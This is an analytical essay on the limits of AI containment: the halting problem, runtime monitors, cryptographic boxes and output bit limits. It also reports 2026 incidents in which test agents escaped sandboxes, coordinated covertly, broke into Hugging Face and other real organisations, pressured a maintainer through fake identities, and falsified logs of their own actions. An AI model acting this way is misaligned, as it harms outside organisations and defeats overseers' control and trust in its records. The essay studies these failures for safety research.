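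The same method works on HaltHarm. The monitor lets it run T for as long as T takes. If T never stops, HaltHarm runs forever and the monitor never intervenes. If T stops, the next instruction is HarmHumans, and the monitor ends the program there. The monitor prevents harm in both cases without solving the halting problem. It differs from the Control function that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible because Control has to disable a harmful program before it starts, whereas the monitor starts every program.

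It is easy here because HarmHumans is a labelled instruction, which real harm is not. A monitor can block the command "open valve 3", but it can't determine from the command what the valve is connected to. It can detect that an AI is about to send an email, but not that the email will persuade someone to do something terrible. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish between a monitor that can't compute whether a rule is about to be broken and one that can't observe the relevant events. For an AI that talks to people, observation is the harder problem, and more computing power won't solve it.

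Monitors also can't enforce every rule exactly. Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A monitor can stop a seller's program from doing anything except delivering the goods after a customer has paid, but it can't make the program deliver them. It can't exactly enforce "no information about the secret gets out" either. Whether the message "yes" reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor can observe only what the program did send. Operators have to use a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding all messages after the program has read a file, which also blocks harmless messages.

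Schneider lists conditions that must hold even for rules that suit a monitor, and a capable AI might try to undermine them. The monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Somebody must also have identified every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. That last condition is Lampson's old difficulty of listing the channels, which is unrelated to the halting problem.

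### Undecidable viruses and the antivirus industry

Computer security has its own undecidability theorem. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs and proved that no procedure can tell every virus from every other program. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. A program could run D on itself and infect other programs only if D reports that it is not a virus, so either verdict would be wrong. In *Computer Viruses*, published in *Computers & Security*, Cohen (1987) concluded that defending against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

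Companies still built and sold antivirus software. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains that the theorem only means that a detector that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong. Vendors decide how many false alarms their customers will tolerate and how many missed viruses are acceptable. Cohen had already suggested accepting both kinds of error to catch many viruses. He also noted that any particular virus can be detected. One of his examples had 1234567 as its first line, so a computer could refuse to run any program that began that way. But an attacker who knew about the check could change the line to 123456.

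Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list virus detection as an undecidable problem, along with the detection of behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The trigger problem would also arise with an AI that behaved well until it saw some signal. They also discuss what analysts can do in practice.

The history of antivirus software is good evidence that an undecidable problem can have useful partial solutions, but weaker evidence that a partial solution would be enough for a superintelligence. If a scanner misses a virus, people can usually clean up the damage and update the scanner to detect it in future. They may not get that chance after a superintelligence escapes. And since Cohen found that a suitably written virus can get round any particular detection scheme, a test that can miss dangerous programs would be a poor choice against an AI that was looking for such gaps. A cautious test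 or a monitor would be better.

Both would still depend on a definition of bad behaviour, which is hard to write even for ordinary software. Cohen's definition of a virus includes a compiler that produces a new version of itself. Evans mentions programs that replace the advertisements on web pages. Such a program may be malicious, or it may be an ad blocker the user installed on purpose. He sees no theoretical reason why software that watches for malicious behaviour couldn't be perfect, if someone could define that behaviour precisely in a way that doesn't also block useful programs.

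### Later impossibility results

Other researchers have continued to derive limits on AI safety from computability theory. Roman Yampolskiy, who also worked on containment with Babcock, has argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the idea that proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents cannot be fully verified. He used the term broadly and informally. Part of the concern is that people cannot be certain of a result when they have to trust whatever verifies it. The replies above don't remove that concern, because a proof checker can have a bug, and even a correct checker can verify against the wrong definition.

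Gumbau Mezquita tries to make the idea precise in a preprint. He argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and within a practical amount of time. This fits the replies quite well. A cautious test is incomplete because it rejects some safe programs, and trying all 2^80 inputs is impractical. He describes proof-carrying code, boxing and similar methods as unavoidable sacrifices rather than temporary patches. Supporters of those methods could agree and still think the sacrifice is worth making.

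Gumbau Mezquita's most interesting argument is that no general algorithm can determine whether a self-modifying AI certified as safe today will still be safe after its next modification. For example, a safe system's update procedure might run a program T and install a dangerous new version only if T stops. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep its certificate automatically, and that such a system is no longer general.

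That conclusion is too strong as a claim about what people can build. The operator could keep a fixed proof checker outside the AI and install a new version only if it came with a valid proof of safety. The AI could then keep changing, and every version would satisfy the operator's definition of safety. The AI would miss some safe improvements because it couldn't prove them safe, which is usual with a cautious test. Whether it would still count as general depends on how much it missed.

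Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. This worry is reasonable for supervisors that have to understand everything the AI does, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker or to Schneider's two-state monitor, which are far simpler than the programs they check.

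*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to argue for what it claims is a proof that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general AI. As with the 2021 theorem, undecidability rules out a method that works for every agent, but showing that no particular agent can be aligned takes a further argument.

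Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose a mixture of agents with different goals that keep one another from becoming dominant, instead of forcing every agent to be aligned. They ran ten ethical debates among language models, in which a human or a deliberately contrary model tried to change the others' opinions, and analysed 1,029 comments. Openly available models shifted their opinions more often than proprietary ones and expressed a wider range of views. The debates measured how easily the models changed what they said, but not whether a mixture of agents would stop one of them from doing harm. The proposal also doesn't avoid undecidability, because a group of interacting programs is itself a program, and no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every such group.

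Undecidability isn't the only theoretical obstacle. A paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, finds barriers to efficient filtering even where nothing is undecidable.

### Why a cryptographic box is outside the theorem

An administrator can enforce a rule without finding out whether a program would have broken it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence must stay secret. An untrusted program may list the folder's contents, but it must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, since it would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. But the administrator can alter the program so that every listing it receives leaves the file out. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and a program that would have ignored the file works as before.

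A cryptographic box relies on the same idea. The operator encrypts the AI, and the machine runs it the same way whether it is harmless or harmful. Nobody computes Harm(R, D), so the proof that no algorithm can compute it correctly for every program does not rule out the box. Breaking the encryption, in turn, would not make harm any easier to predict.

The impossibility proofs themselves assume some form of confinement. Evans proves Cohen's result by attaching an infection routine to the end of an arbitrary program P, much as HaltHarm attaches a harmful one. To keep P from infecting anything while it runs, he has it write to temporary copies of the files, which are later destroyed. Alfonseca and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that a Turing machine is isolated from the world. Both proofs therefore rely on being able to run a program harmlessly without first working out what it will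 do.

The box doesn't meet the 2021 paper's stricter definition of containment, however, because an encrypted AI can't do even harmless things until someone decrypts its output. At that point the operator needs an output gate, which again has to judge whether the output is harmful.

The question's difficulty depends on what the AI has produced. A simple gate can always check a list of prime factors. If the output is a new AI, like the one Christiano wanted Hal to design, predicting what it will do is again the problem in the theorem. Besides demanding a proof, the gate could test the design under encryption for a limited time, though this would require another very slow run. After decryption, the operator could run the new AI under a run-time monitor.

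A monitor would be less useful while the AI was encrypted. From outside the box it could read only ciphertext, so it would have to run under the encryption too. Even then it couldn't stop the run early, but it could replace the AI's output with zeros. The halting problem doesn't arise inside the box, because the operator of an FHE system has to fix the length of the run in advance.

If the output is advice to people, computability is a minor part of the difficulty. The gate can process every word of a finite message, but it has no test to apply, because nobody has defined exactly which advice is harmful.

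## Real AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

A common-sense criticism of both the cryptographic proofs and the undecidability theorems is that a correct proof can be of little use if real failures happen for reasons it doesn't cover. The failures of 2026 make it possible to check this criticism. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during a test. All three were measuring how well the agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are poor evidence about how often ordinary AI products misbehave.

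### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox meant to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. But agents often need to install software, so they could reach a package service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet to download packages. OpenAI writes in its technical report that these controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time.

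Containment failed at the package service. Agents left notes for one another in its storage. At first they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. The notes used one of the most obvious channels on Lampson's list, a file that somebody else will read later. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

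Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. The investigators didn't try to confirm OpenAI's own report, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their remit.

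OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using the notes and agents getting onto the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the improvised message board, but according to OpenAI's report, on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to be stopped. The package service broke down on 4 July under the agents' activity. Engineers rebuilt it, the tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began the investigation that traced the break-in to its own agents only on 19 July, after an internal alert. The agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters the same day.

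OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access. It also requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever its strongest models use tools in training or tests. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

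### Anthropic's open connection

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude was supposed to attack fictional machines on a private network, and its instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break through anything to get out.

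The three versions of Claude involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
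- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, and it promised more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its suppliers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the review missed and the company found only after assembling further records for METR in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

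Other companies had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests, and describes the breaches as a single issue. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own risk assessors'. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they are allowed to publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

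### Internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

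In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

The sandbox separating the agents from AISI's own systems held, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI's mistake was that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. The team stopped the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during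 a test, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's live site and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data. The agents were in a test involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts.

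### Would a cryptographic box have prevented this?

A cryptographic box would have prevented all three incidents, because an agent inside one can't send a readable message to anyone until an output gate releases it. But the agents also couldn't have done the work they were given, at least as the tests were set up:

| Test | What the agents needed | How they reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software packages | Through unknown flaws in the package service |
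| Anthropic | A network of fictional machines | Through a connection left open by mistake |
| AISI | Tools from the internet | Through a connection opened on purpose |

An operator could try to put everything the agent needs inside the encryption too. This seems possible in principle for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, whose targets were never meant to be on the internet, but the overhead of FHE would make it far too slow.

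A cryptographic box would also be unnecessary for preventing break-ins like these. An operator who had collected all the software in advance could have kept the agents away from real companies, without any encryption, by running the test on ordinary computers with no outside connection. A cryptographic box also protects against physical side channels and flaws in the sandbox, but these agents reached other organisations through ordinary networks.

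Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy described the trade-off between security and usefulness in 2016. Every channel that lets a contained AI do more useful work is also a possible way out. A cryptographic box is near the secure end of this trade-off, and AISI's test was near the useful end. The trade-off is especially difficult for safety tests, because an overly restricted test may underestimate what an AI can do once released. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

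### Did undecidability matter?

Undecidability explains none of the three failures. Anthropic and Irregular needed to check whether particular machines could reach the internet, which doesn't require predicting what every possible program will do. OpenAI's responders already knew about the message board in June and let the test continue. AISI did fail to predict what its agents would do, but it was running a few particular models, and the halting theorem didn't prevent it from watching them more closely.

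The theorem comes closest to being relevant in the tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it contains an exploitable flaw, so someone who builds a test from arbitrary programs can't always know whether a solution exists. The designer can avoid this by starting from a known flaw and confirming that the intended solution works. Developers can also train agents to give up, and OpenAI says it is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

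### How many bits are safe to read?

If an operator runs an AI in a box with no tools and no network, the remaining channel is the output that people read. An output of k bits can be any of 2^k messages, so each additional bit doubles the number of messages the AI can choose from.

In the comments on Terrisse's 2023 plan, a reader asked whether it would limit the output to n bits, and suggested that 2^16 bits might not be enough to persuade someone to release the AI. Terrisse thought that was far too many, because 2^16 bits can hold 8,192 characters of text. He expected even 256 bits to be too many if people examined them thoroughly. For comparison, he mentioned the Arecibo message, a simple picture that astronomers radioed into space in 1974.

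| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| A choice from a numbered list | 10 | 1,024 |
| 32 characters of text | 256 | About 10^77 |
| The Arecibo message | 1,679 | About 10^505 |
| 8,192 characters of text | 65,536 | About 10^19,728 |

Terrisse's figures are guesses, and neither he nor the reader had a way to test them.

A limit on bits is most useful when it is low enough for people to consider every possible message before they run the AI. With a ten-bit limit, a team could read all 1,024 possible messages and remove any it wouldn't want to act on. The AI could still choose the most harmful of the rest, but it couldn't surprise anyone with a new argument. With 256 bits, nobody could read all the possibilities. The limit also has to cover every run, because an operator who asks for a ten-bit answer each day receives 3,650 bits in a year, more than twice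 as many as the Arecibo message.

Schroeder de Witt argues that even a few bits can do a lot of harm. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because it had recognised in its reasoning that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and according to OpenAI the first one went ahead. "GO" takes up only 16 bits in ordinary text encoding, but it had this effect because the agents already had a shared plan and the first agent treated the message as permission. Someone who has been waiting for a box to approve a project might react similarly to a one-bit "yes".

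The agent in AISI's test could write at length and invent supporters, but it didn't persuade the open-source maintainer. This one failure is weak evidence of safety, since an AI that tries many people needs to succeed only once. AISI also found that an agent had tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An operator who used an AI to screen a box's output would therefore have to consider whether the output could manipulate the screener.

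### What stronger guarantees could add

None of the three organisations was relying on a cryptographic box or a proof that its sandbox was secure. The incidents are therefore evidence of weak practice, and they don't show that stronger guarantees are worthless.

OpenAI's case is the best argument for formal proofs. The company had tested its sandbox and still missed the flaws that its agents found. A proof can cover flaws that nobody has discovered, and it wouldn't need to cover the AI itself. For instance, programmers could write a much simpler package service that serves files from a fixed list and never stores anything an agent sends, then prove that it does only this. Such a service would have closed the routes the agents used to send messages and reach the internet, as long as no other path connected the sandboxes. The agents would have had to do without any package missing from the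 list, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than running them under encryption.

A proof would have helped Anthropic less, because the operators thought the sandbox had no internet connection when it did, and a theorem that assumed no connection would not have applied. They would have needed to check that assumption before each run. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet access path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. At AISI, even a perfect proof of the sandbox would have changed nothing, because the agents used access that AISI had given them.

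Formal methods may also be needed for the monitoring that all three organisations are expanding. One of Schneider's conditions for a run-time monitor is that the program it monitors can't alter it, and OpenAI's agents were already working on a similar kind of tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But people reviewing an incident depend on the same records, so a monitor should record each action somewhere the agent can't write. Engineers could try to prove that property for a small logging program.
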